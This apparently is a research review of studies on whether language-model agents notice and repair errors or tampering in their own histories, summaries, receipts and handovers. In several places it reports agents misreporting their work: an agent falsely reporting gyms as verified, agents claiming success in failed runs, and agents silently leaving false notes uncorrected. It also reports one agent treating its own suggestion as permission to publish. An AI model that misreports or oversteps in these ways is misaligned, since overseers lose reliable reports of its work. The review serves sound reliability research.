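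The inserted text was the start of the model's reasoning, the first 25 or so words of its reply, or a complete earlier reply. After a complete earlier reply, the user asked for a final answer.

Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of the insertions that went against its preference, and never flagged an untouched conversation. Its balanced accuracy was therefore between 55% and 68%, highest when the insertion was reasoning and lowest when it was a complete earlier reply. Because it raised no false alarms in this test, its flags would be trustworthy even if insertions were rare, but it missed most of the insertions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also did better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 almost never flagged anything.

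Measured accuracy at detecting prefills depended strongly on the wording of the question, so a single figure means little without the question used. In a separate comparison on inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy rose from 72% with the standard question to 86% when the question explained how prefills work and what signs to look for, and to 96% when the model could reason before answering. For complete earlier replies, the same changes raised it from near chance to around 70%. A plainer question, asking whether the model had written every word of its previous turns, lowered accuracy for every type of insertion.

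Some of this detection depends on flaws in the insertions. Testers can't write into Opus 4.5's hidden reasoning, so Wang and colleagues put the inserted reasoning in its visible reply, between markers. When they asked the model to explain its verdicts, 97% of its explanations for flagged reasoning mentioned an unusual format, mainly those markers, which a normal reply to a casual question would rarely contain. For the other two types, it mostly cited a style that didn't sound like its own. Having another model reword the inserted text made all three Claude models more likely to flag it, which is consistent with their detecting unfamiliar style.

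In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same 198 existing conversations, each with one assistant message replaced, usually with text by another model. The models rated how likely it was that a given message came from a different source. On AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.80, GPT-5.2 scored 0.66 and GPT-4o scored 0.43. The tested models hadn't written the original assistant messages either, so the experiment measures whether a model can spot a change of author within a conversation, not whether it recognises its own writing.

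Models that could tell that something was wrong often couldn't say where. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly judged that a message came from another source but marked only one of its 13 sentences as foreign, when all of them were. An agent that needs to remove a false entry from its notes has to locate the entry as well as detect that something is wrong.

### Comparing a reply with a stored intention

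Besides using style as a clue, a model could compare the text in its turn with what it had intended to write. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for signs of such recognition inside models that had gone through post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

One sign was the model's confidence. A model assigns a probability p to every possible next token, and the entropy of these probabilities is

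H = −Σ p · log p

The entropy of a model's predictions is high when the model spreads probability over many continuations and low when it puts nearly all of it on one. Each of five models had lower entropy when reading its own replies than when reading any other model's replies to the same prompts. The effect was absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. Llama-3.1-70B didn't show it before post-training. This is recognition only in a weak sense, because the model produces no output identifying the replies as its own.

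Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B to answer a request and then state whether someone else had written the start of its answer. Some requests were open, such as "think of a food and explain why it is interesting", and others were specific, such as "describe haggis". With an open request, the model had usually settled on a topic before it wrote the first word. When the researchers began its answer to the food request with "Haggis is", it usually reported the insertion. The probability of a correct report ranged from 56% to 99% across five topics.

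The researchers then changed the model's internal state without changing the text. As a model reads, it stores the results of processing each token and uses them to process later tokens. They replaced the stored results for the open request with those for the haggis request. The model's stored intention now matched the inserted opening, and the probability that it would report an insertion fell below 1% for four of the topics and to 16% for the fifth. When the model had freely chosen another food, the same replacement made it disown its own answer. This happened in all eight topics tested, though in some of them only when the researchers made the replacement at a particular moment.

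These results suggest that the model compares a stored intention with what appears in its turn. The replacement still worked when the researchers made it after the complete answer, just before the verdict, so the model seems to make this comparison only when it has to report on it. The part of the change related to surprise at the incoming text did not affect the verdict, so the explicit reports probably rely on a different mechanism from the drop in entropy.

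Asvin G. and Lindsey tested explicit reports on only one older model, with short prompts and no tools. If the finding extends to agents, compaction could weaken their ability to detect errors. Once the harness has replaced the user's message with a summary, the model can form an intention only from that summary. If the summary is false, the intention would still match it, so there would be no mismatch to reveal the error.

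### The same error under another label

The label on a sentence can affect both whether a model recognises who wrote it and whether the model notices that it is wrong. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning on a maths or logic problem. They kept only problems on which the model carried on for two turns without correcting the claim. Then they asked the model to audit its reasoning and identify any wrong intermediate result.

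In the baseline version, the claim appeared only in the model's own reasoning. In the other versions, it appeared again, word for word, as a user message, a tool result or an entry in the system's memory. The table shows how often the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong, in per cent. Each row covers 30 problems.

| Model and task | Own reasoning only | Also from the user | Also from a tool | Also in memory |
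|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, logic | 0 | 93 | 27 | 77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, maths | 0 | 60 | 3 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, logic | 0 | 80 | 57 | 63 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 17 | 43 | 43 | 70 |
| Phi-4-14B, maths | 20 | 93 | 93 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 12B, maths | 30 | 97 | not available | 97 |
| GPT-4o, maths | 40 | 90 | 87 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53 | 93 | 90 | 93 |
| Qwen3-30B, maths | 53 | 50 | 53 | 83 |
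| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, maths | 67 | 73 | 67 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple-choice logic | 67 | 73 | 83 | 80 |
| gpt-oss-20B, maths | 77 | 93 | 80 | 93 |

The best label raised the rate by a statistically significant 23 to 93 points in ten rows. The exceptions were gpt-oss-20B and the multiple-choice problems, where the baseline was already high.

Repeating the claim might raise the rate simply by drawing attention to it. Chen and colleagues checked this with Qwen2.5-72B on maths. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 7 points. Repeating it outside the reasoning, between neutral markers and with no speaker named, raised the rate from 17% to 40%, and presenting it as memory raised it to 70%. Nearly half of the total gain therefore came from setting the claim apart, and the rest from the memory label. A general warning in the prompt that earlier thoughts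 might contain errors helped little, and the model flagged the claim in only 3% of cases.

Chen and colleagues conclude that models' failure to correct their own errors largely comes from labelling. This goes further than their experiment supports, because the errors were inserted rather than made by the models. They also selected problems on which the models had already failed to react, so the rates don't show how common the failure is. In a small check, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 flagged the claim every time in every version, so there was no effect. Newer models that reason at length may have much less of this problem.

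Relabelling also barely changed the final answers. The models often recalculated the right result without mentioning that the earlier one was wrong. This is harmless in a maths problem, but an agent that works around a false note without saying so leaves the note in its record, where it may affect a later step or be repeated in a summary.

The effect of the label could make confusion between speakers either less or more harmful. An agent that mistakes its own factual claim for the user's may check it more carefully. But Dwyer's agent mistook its own suggestion for the user's instruction, and because agents are supposed to follow the user's instructions, it treated the suggestion as permission to publish.

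### How past errors lead to new ones

Undetected errors can leave false facts in the record and make a model more likely to err again. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found the second effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and call it self-conditioning.

Their task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary D that gives each of a set of common words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn t the user names one word k, and the model has to update a running total:

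S_t = S_(t−1) + D[k]

The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an update as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong. A model could therefore score perfectly without detecting any earlier error.

Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Larger models were less affected by length, but not by errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfectly accurate after a correct history but still got worse as errors accumulated. Sinha and colleagues suggest that these models partly continue the pattern in their context, so a history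 full of mistakes makes another mistake likely.

This matters for long tasks because simple forecasts assume that errors don't affect one another. If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would have an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 98%, it would have the same chance of completing only 34. With self-conditioning, accuracy per step falls after each error, so a model that has made one mistake is more likely to make another than these figures imply.

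Qwen3 models that reason before answering didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. They may not have detected the errors, though, since their written reasoning never referred to their earlier answers. Ignoring those answers works here because the user's messages contain everything needed to recalculate the total, but it wouldn't help an agent with a false receipt.

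Asking models to check their previous total at every turn helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks made the conversation longer, and accuracy later collapsed as the models ran out of context space. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made new mistakes while checking. Showing Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns worked better, but an agent that saw only recent turns would also lose its instructions.

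Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in 20% of the failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a shopping benchmark) and 48% on ALFWorld. These estimates are loose because they count runs in which the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes, and an agent may also do that because it doesn't know what else to try.

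### Answering, volunteering and acting

A model can show that it detects errors in its context by answering correctly when asked whether there are any, by pointing them out unprompted, or by changing what it does next because of them. In ordinary use, an agent mostly needs to do the last two, but researchers have mostly measured the first.

| Study | When asked | Unprompted | In its actions |
|---|---|---|---|
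| Wang and colleagues | Reports of inserted text | Mentions of tampering while continuing | Return to its own preference |
| Asvin G. and Lindsey | Reports of an inserted opening | Not measured | Not measured |
| Chen and colleagues | Flagging of a false claim during an audit | Used only to select problems | Final answers |
| Sinha and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Accuracy of later steps |

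Models mention tampering far less often when they aren't asked about it. When Wang and colleagues told the 14 models only to continue the conversations with a replaced message, each model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its continuations. In one conversation, about how to cope with a Holocaust denier, the replacement was an irrelevant paragraph about a programming tool. Claude Sonnet 4 put the chance of tampering at 100% when asked, but when told only to continue, it went on discussing the denier and never mentioned the paragraph. Ignoring the paragraph may have been the most helpful response to the user, but if an agent also fails to mention a false entry in its record, nobody gets a chance to correct it.

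What a model does is also partly independent of what it reports. In the preference test, Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes recognised the inserted text but followed it anyway, and sometimes returned to its own preference while maintaining that it had written everything. The table shows how often each happened, as a percentage of the cases in which the inserted text argued against the model's preference.

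| Inserted text | Flagged it but followed it | Didn't flag it but returned to its own preference |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the reasoning | 11 | 25 |
| Opening words of the reply | 28 | 12 |
| Complete earlier reply | 4 | 28 |

The second column doesn't necessarily show hidden detection, because a model with a stable preference may express it again whoever wrote the earlier text. The first column is more worrying for recovery because it shows, as one ToolMaze case did, that a model can report an error correctly and still not fix it.

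Models can often repair errors when asked to improve a text. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to plant errors in 2,000 answers to difficult questions, for instance by swapping cause and effect or deleting a vital condition from a command. When asked to improve the answers without any hint, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of the errors and Qwen3-8B fixed 43%. With simulated user feedback, the rates rose to 96% and 78%. Gemini 3 Flash may have found the errors more easily because it had planted them. The study doesn't report how often a request for improvement damages a correct answer, the equivalent of a false alarm.

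A model that checks its work a second time may miss the same errors again. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash compare two of Qwen3-8B's revisions, only one of which had fixed the planted error. Gemini picked the right one 88% of the time for errors it had itself fixed without feedback, but 72% of the time for errors it had fixed only with feedback. A harness therefore gains less from a second check by the same model than the model's average accuracy as a judge suggests.

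A harness could also warn the model in advance. When Wang and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 at the outset that its turns might contain inserted text, the share of insertions it flagged rose by 24 to 28 percentage points, and it returned to its own preference 17 to 45 points more often. But when an earlier reply was complete and unaltered, the model wrongly backed away from it in 12% of conversations with the warning and 1% without.

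## Why noticing an error often does not repair it

An agent that recognises an error in its record may still leave it there. To repair the error, the agent has to give up the belief behind it, find the correct information and undo whatever the mistake has changed. A warning may help the agent give up the belief, but it doesn't help with the other two steps.

### Evidence that agents had and did not use

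*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several models work on one task and exchange messages. In 68 of the runs (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the fatal error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 runs. In 41, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify the others' work noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

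*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) reports the same behaviour in an experiment with single messages. A model received enough evidence to answer a question correctly, along with a wrong answer from another model. When it followed the wrong answer, its written reasoning often cited the correct evidence first.

In 29 of the 95 runs, an agent, a tool or a checker flagged that something was wrong. Agents retried, replanned or responded in some other way in 34 runs, including some where no definite problem had been flagged. None of these responses fully removed the faulty state, and only four removed part of it.

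Typically, the agent made a new plan but kept the old belief. Several of the runs came from Magentic-One, a system where a coordinating agent keeps a record of progress and watches for loops. The coordinator often noticed a loop and ordered a different next action. But the belief that had caused the loop stayed in the record, so the loop came back in another form. The booking agent would make the same mistake if a guest wrote that the restaurant still had the party booked for Friday and the agent replied with a clearer message about Saturday.

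A repair can also fix one false belief and miss another. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent whose memory placed it in a bathroom, with a pot containing an unknown substance. Its next observation showed a kitchen and an empty pot. The agent corrected the room in its memory but kept the claim about the pot. Later, the room recorded in its memory was wrong again.

Restoring an earlier checkpoint would often not have helped either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* estimates that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have started with the same fault.

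The paper uses a simple model to show how repair affects a long run's chance of survival. At each step, an error-free run picks up an error with probability q. A run with an error fails permanently with probability b, is repaired with probability r, and otherwise continues with the error. With invented values of q = 3% and b = 5%, a run that never repairs its errors has about a 10% chance of surviving 100 steps. If r is 25%, the chance is about 60%. Better detection improves survival in this model only if it raises r, the probability of repair.

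The 95 runs are a poor guide to how often detection raises r, because all of them failed. If an agent notices its mistake and repairs it, the run will usually succeed and so be left out of the sample. Even so, some of these runs contained successful repairs. In 11 of them, the annotator placed the fatal error later than human labellers had, mostly because the agents had repaired the earlier mistake and then failed because of a different one.

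The annotator was a language model, Claude, and nobody has measured how well its judgments about the use of evidence agree with human ones. In runs where humans had labeled the decisive step, Claude's choice was within one step of theirs 59% of the time. The runs come from collections published in 2025, so the agents are older than current ones. In about half of the Magentic-One runs, a content filter stopped the coordinator and the harness made up a final answer. Some of those agents might have repaired the error had they been able to continue.

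### A truthful note against a cleaned-up history

To find out what helps an agent repair a known error, a tester has to change what the agent knows and hold everything else fixed. Pakhomov and colleagues did this with their 319 frozen states from AgentCE-Bench, in each of which an agent had saved a wrong value in a grid:

1. They prepared four versions of the agent's history. The grid itself held the same wrong value in all four.
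2. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued once from every version, for a total of 2,552 runs.
3. They looked at the first three squares that still needed a correct value (or two, if only two remained) and counted how many were right at the end. They call this share recovery.

| Version | What the history contains | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The wrong entry and the receipt that confirmed it | 50.1 |
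| Neutral note | The same, plus a message with no useful content | 50.6 |
| Truthful note | The same, plus a message that identifies the wrong entry, gives the correct value and warns that the grid still holds the wrong one | 65.8 |
| Rewritten | An entry with the correct value and a receipt confirming it, though the grid still holds the wrong one | 43.7 |

The truthful note raised recovery by 15.2 points over the neutral one. Rewriting the history lowered recovery by 6.4 points compared with leaving the mistake visible. The difference between the two effects is 21.6 points (95% interval 18 to 25) and appeared in both models.

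Suppose the booking agent moved the table to Sunday by mistake. In the truthful version, it reads a note that it chose Sunday, that the user wanted Saturday and that the booking is still for Sunday. In the rewritten version, its history shows a successful move to Saturday, while the restaurant still has the booking for Sunday. Because the rewritten history shows no error, it gives the agent no reason to check the booking.

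### Did the note help by being true?

The note also supplied the answer, which could explain the gain even if learning about the mistake didn't help. Pakhomov and colleagues tested this in separate runs from the same states. A note that identified the wrong entry without correcting it raised recovery by 1.6 points over a neutral note, with an interval that included zero. A note that gave only the correct value raised it by 11.7 points over the original history, and the full note raised it by 16.5.

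This is the clearest evidence that noticing an error is not enough to repair it. The agents had been told which entry was wrong and had tools for looking up the right one, but on average they did little better than agents that had been told nothing. The warning alone may have helped GPT-5.5 slightly, as its score rose by 3.5 points, but Claude Sonnet 5 did not improve.

The presence of the answer can't fully explain the result, though, because the rewritten history contained it too. If agents simply copied correct values they could see, they should have done better with the rewritten history than with the original, but they did worse.

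Perhaps agents use the record to see what remains to be done and don't go back to squares marked as finished, which would explain why they left the falsely corrected square alone. However, that square accounted for only 2.3 of the 6.4 points lost. The other 4.1 came from squares that the edit didn't mention, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that loss.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers corrected one of two wrong squares in the grid and rewrote the history to claim that the agent had set one of the two correctly. On squares that neither change had touched, the benefit of the correction was 4.6 points larger when the claim was about the corrected square than when it was about the other one. No version supplied the answers to those squares, so agreement between the history and the environment seems to help by itself. But almost all of the effect came from one of the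 two squares, and the researchers could not collect all the planned runs.

The truthful note and the rewritten entry also differ in who seems to have written them. The note arrived as a user message, while the entry appeared as the agent's own action. Chen and colleagues found that older models reject a false claim more easily when it comes from someone else, so the apparent author alone might give the note an advantage. To separate the effect of truth from that of authorship, a tester would also need a false note from the user and a truthful correction inside the agent's own history, neither of which exists yet.

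The 24-step limit probably matters less. Agents with the rewritten history used all their steps in 80% of runs, compared with 60% for agents with the truthful note, so some might have caught up with more steps. But the gap between the two edits was already 26 percentage points after six steps, when nearly all the runs were still going.

The note also helped mainly with the square it named, which accounted for 11.6 of the 15.2 points gained. In the 47 states where that square was not scored, GPT-5.5 gained 8 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 11. A truthful note can therefore repair the mistake it describes without making the agent more careful about the rest of the task.

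### True and false receipts

In the AppWorld experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues varied both the record and the environment. For each of 65 tasks, they combined a receipt reporting success or failure with a database change that was present or missing. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued twice from each of the four combinations, for 1,040 runs in total. The table shows the percentage of runs in which they completed the whole task.

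| Receipt | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Reports success | 28.46 (false receipt) | 48.85 (true receipt) |
| Reports failure | 45.38 (true receipt) | 38.46 (false receipt) |

With a true receipt, agents did almost equally well whether the write had worked or not. A false one lowered success in both cases. The interaction measures how far the effect of a success receipt depends on the database:

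- **Change missing:** 28.46 − 45.38 = −16.92 points
- **Change present:** 48.85 − 38.46 = +10.39 points
- **Interaction:** 10.39 − (−16.92) = 27.31 points

The interaction would be zero if agents ignored receipts and always checked the database, but its 97.5% interval runs from 14 to 42 points. Pakhomov and colleagues repeated the experiment with six more models, and the interaction was positive at the same confidence level for six of the eight. The clearest exception was GPT-4o mini, which repeated the original request in more than half of its runs regardless of what was on the receipt.

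The two kinds of false receipt cause different problems. A false report of failure leads some agents to repeat a completed action, which explains the many duplicate records that Claude Sonnet 5 created. Skipping an action that is still needed explains only part of the harm from a false report of success. GPT-5.5 repeated the missing request in 51% of runs with a false success receipt and 46% with a true failure receipt, yet it completed the task in only 41% of the false success runs, compared with 67% of the true failure runs.

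GPT-5.5 often seems to have noticed that the change was missing and still failed. A repeated request is only a rough sign of this, because the request might have come too late or gone wrong. On tasks where the write had added a new record, GPT-5.5 put an exact copy of the missing record into the database in 54% of runs with the false receipt and 70% with the true one. That would explain some of the difference in success.

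The receipts also differed in content. The failure receipt included the phrase "no application data was changed", which seems to encourage the agent to try again. The success receipt was the tool's ordinary reply, such as "Draft created" with an identification number. When the draft was missing, that number matched nothing, which may have caused additional errors. Some of the 27 points may therefore come from these differences rather than from whether the receipts were true. A comparison using two equally detailed receipts would settle this.

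I also don't expect the effect to be this large everywhere. When Pakhomov and colleagues tested rewriting the history and repairing the grid, alone and together, on AgentCE-Bench, the interaction was only 3.9 points and was clear for just one of three models.

### What this means for editing a history

A harness that removes a failed step from an agent's history should first undo the step's effects. If it can't, the history should show the mistake and say that it still needs fixing. Adding the correct value would help much more, but a harness rarely knows it. (Pakhomov and colleagues took theirs from the benchmark's answer key.)

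The case for removing errors from an agent's history is that a visible mistake can lead the model to repeat it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found this in six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. After the harness recorded a failed tool call and its error message, the probability that a model would repeat the call rose from 6% to 54%. Most of the increase came from seeing the text of the call again, regardless of the result. But Pakhomov and colleagues point out that, in the same experiments, removing the failed step and starting afresh did not raise task success. The AgentCE-Bench results suggest that a false history harms current models' performance more than one that still shows the mistake, at least when the mistake's effects remain.

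Pakhomov and colleagues changed one entry or added one note at a time, and did not test a complete method for summarising or repairing histories. They recommend testing such methods in the same way, by restoring a saved state, applying the method and checking whether the agent finishes the task.

### How summaries create new errors

Compaction rewrites far more than one entry, and it can add errors as well as lose information. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) studied summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote on AppWorld using OpenClaw's compaction prompt. The prompt calls for decisions and remaining work as well as facts. A judging model checked each entry for support in the tool results or the previous summary.

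| Section of the summary | Entries | Without support (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3 |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11 |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21 |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 68 |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86 |

The judge was cautious about finding support, so these shares are probably too high. An unsupported to-do may still be a sensible plan. But after compaction, the agent has no indication of which entries are facts and which are guesses by the model that wrote the summary.

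Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29, that action carried out a specific entry in the summary. No tool result supported 22 of those entries, and three entries contradicted a tool result. In one task, the user wanted to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". In the summary, this became an instruction to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title in the note, including those the friend hadn't asked for. This harness never compacts the task itself, so the user's original wording was still in the agent's context, and the agent could have noticed the difference by rereading it.

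Successful agents probably follow their summaries just as closely, so the 29 runs don't show that following a summary is a mistake. Better evidence comes from removing only the unsupported entries, which raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 points across two benchmarks and two models. The harness had to repeat the removal at every compaction because each summary contained about four new unsupported decisions or to-dos.

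*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) measured how compaction affects an agent's next action. It held the task and environment fixed, gave the agent either the full history or a summary, and sampled 24 next actions from each. Recent events still influenced the agent after compaction, but less strongly and sometimes in a different direction. This could weaken a repair that is under way. If the booking agent has just discovered that the table is still reserved for Friday, a summary might keep the discovery without making it the obvious next thing to fix. *CompAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can finish a task after compaction, also finds that summaries distort the state of a task as well as omitting parts of it.

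### Handing work to another agent

A handover raises the same problem, except that the new agent has no memory of its own to compare with the record. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) gave six models unfinished work from a common source, including customer orders and coding projects, and varied how the models learned about the earlier work. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 met every requirement on 739 tasks.

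| What GPT-5.4 received | All requirements met (%) |
|---|---|
| Summary in prose | 43 |
| Most recent part of the transcript | 45 |
| Structured list of facts, commitments, past actions and remaining work | 52 |
| Full history | 58 |
| The correct current state, from the answer key | 85 |

The full history contained the evidence, but GPT-5.4 often failed to work out the current state from it. Supplying that state raised the score by 27 points. As with the truthful note, part of this gain comes from giving the model the answer, because many of the tasks consist of reporting the state.

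A clear record of completed work usually kept agents from repeating it. Li and colleagues found that in 19 tasks where the structured list stated that an address change was complete, the six models repeated the change in only 2 of 114 runs. This helps when the record is true, but it also suggests that agents would rarely question a false one. Li and colleagues warn that a mistaken report of completion could pass from agent to agent. Such reports are likely, since agents often claim success in failed runs.

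A handover note can reduce this risk by separating what software has checked from what the previous agent believed. *Handoff Debt* (2026), a paper on coding agents that take over interrupted tasks, describes such a note. One part lists the changed files and the latest test result. Another gives the previous agent's understanding of the problem, what remains uncertain and what that agent would do next. For the booking agent, "the database shows Friday" would go in the first part and "I moved it to Saturday" in the second.

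Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Restart*, count an obligation as met only once there is live evidence from the environment. When they tested their method on handovers between models from the same provider, it was about as accurate as having a strong model do the whole task, at 22% to 35% of the cost. This comparison tests the whole method, so it doesn't show how much requiring live evidence contributed.

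### Help from a second model

If agents don't repair errors by themselves, a harness can intervene during the run. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sentry*, built a system that follows an agent and does the following:

1. It checks whether each proposed action is valid. If not, it asks the agent for a corrected one.
2. It looks at the last five steps for other problems, such as loops or claims that the observations don't support.
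3. If it finds one, it gives the agent a diagnosis and up to five lessons from similar failures.
4. Ten steps later, it judges whether the agent has recovered. It saves a new lesson only if the answer is yes.

The agent, the detector and the judge all used the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B. The table compares Sentry with the agent alone and with the best of four other intervention methods.

| Benchmark and measure | Agent alone | Best other method | Sentry |
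|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, average reward out of 100 | 17 | 26 | 47 |
| AppWorld, share of checks passed (%) | 26 | 28 | 39 |
| SWE-bench Lite, software issues resolved (%) | 20 | 24 | 30 |
| Mind2Web Replay, steps completed (%) | 42 | 69 | 74 |

Much of this improvement has little to do with false beliefs. Sentry resolved 93% of invalid actions, which are easy to detect and often easy to correct. It resolved 70% of reasoning problems and 64% of progress problems. When coding agents got stuck on SWE-bench Lite, Sentry got them moving again only 34% of the time.

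Ji and colleagues tested the harder kind of repair at 200 points where Sentry had diagnosed a problem with progress or reasoning. They continued each run twice, once with Sentry's guidance and once without. Agents recovered from the immediate problem in 60.5% of runs with guidance and 33.5% without. The final score was higher with guidance in 74 pairs and lower in 25, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. But in the other 101 pairs, just over half, the final score was the same with or without guidance.

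The comparison had no placebo, so some of the gain might come from interrupting the agent. Other tests suggest that the content matters too, since replacing the relevant lessons with random ones lowered performance by 29% on average. Human annotators agreed with 82% of Sentry's judgments about recovery, so lenient judging by its own model probably doesn't explain the result.

Timing was just as important, because advice that helps a failing run can, like refreshing, harm one that is going well. When Ji and colleagues gave guidance at regular intervals instead of first checking whether the agent needed it, the WebShop score fell to 14, below the 17 that the agent achieved alone. Keeping all the lessons permanently in the agent's context also lowered its score. One agent with permanent recovery rules found a suitable product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought it.

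### Going back and naming the failed check

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) used ordinary software to detect errors. The agents gathered figures with tools and reported a total. One program recalculated the total from the tool results, and another confirmed that the agent had made every required call. When a check failed, the harness returned the agent to the last step where it had gathered facts and let it continue from there. Dubey compared several messages on 55 runs with wrong results, repeating each method three times.

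| What the harness did after going back | Runs repaired (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing more, just a fresh attempt | 16 |
| Named the failed check, without any values | 45 |
| Asked the agent to check its work | 36 |
| Described the error, with values | 36 |
| Told the agent to use its calculator | 28 |

The fresh attempt is a control that shows how many runs would have improved by luck. Only the message that named the failed check was clearly better after correcting for the number of methods tested. That message raised success across all 120 runs from 52% to 73%. It broke no correct runs, because the checks had raised no false alarms.

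This seems to contradict Pakhomov and colleagues, whose agents barely improved when told where the error was but improved a great deal when given the correct value. The results probably differ because the agents made different kinds of errors. Dubey's agents usually had the right figures but had added them up wrongly or left something out, so checking again carefully could be enough. The harness had also removed the wrong answer from the record before they tried again. In AgentCE-Bench, the wrong value was still in both the history and the grid, and the agent had to search for the right one.

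Dubey's method suits tasks in which software can check the answer and nothing irreversible has happened since the error. If the booking agent has miscounted the guests, the harness can take it back a step and tell it which check failed. In a small test with deliberately introduced faults, the method repaired four of five cases in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but none in which the tool itself was broken. The experiments used small models and simulated tools, so stronger agents may need less help with arithmetic and more with other errors.

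### When the reported error is not real

An agent that readily responds to reports of errors may also respond to false ones. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) told agents that correct work was wrong when the agents had no local way to check the accusation. The right response was to keep the work and ask for evidence. Across 14 recent models running in Claude Code, agents damaged correct work in up to 60% of runs. Stronger models often damaged it after finding saved evidence that it had been right.

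These agents had the opposite problem from the agents in the 95 failed runs, who kept a false belief despite evidence against it. In both cases, agents saw the relevant evidence but didn't base their next action on it. Mao and colleagues reduced the resulting harm by 74% with a gate in the harness that used signals from the benchmark as the agent worked. An ordinary harness would have to get such signals itself, for instance by querying the database before it lets the agent change a booking that someone has said is wrong.
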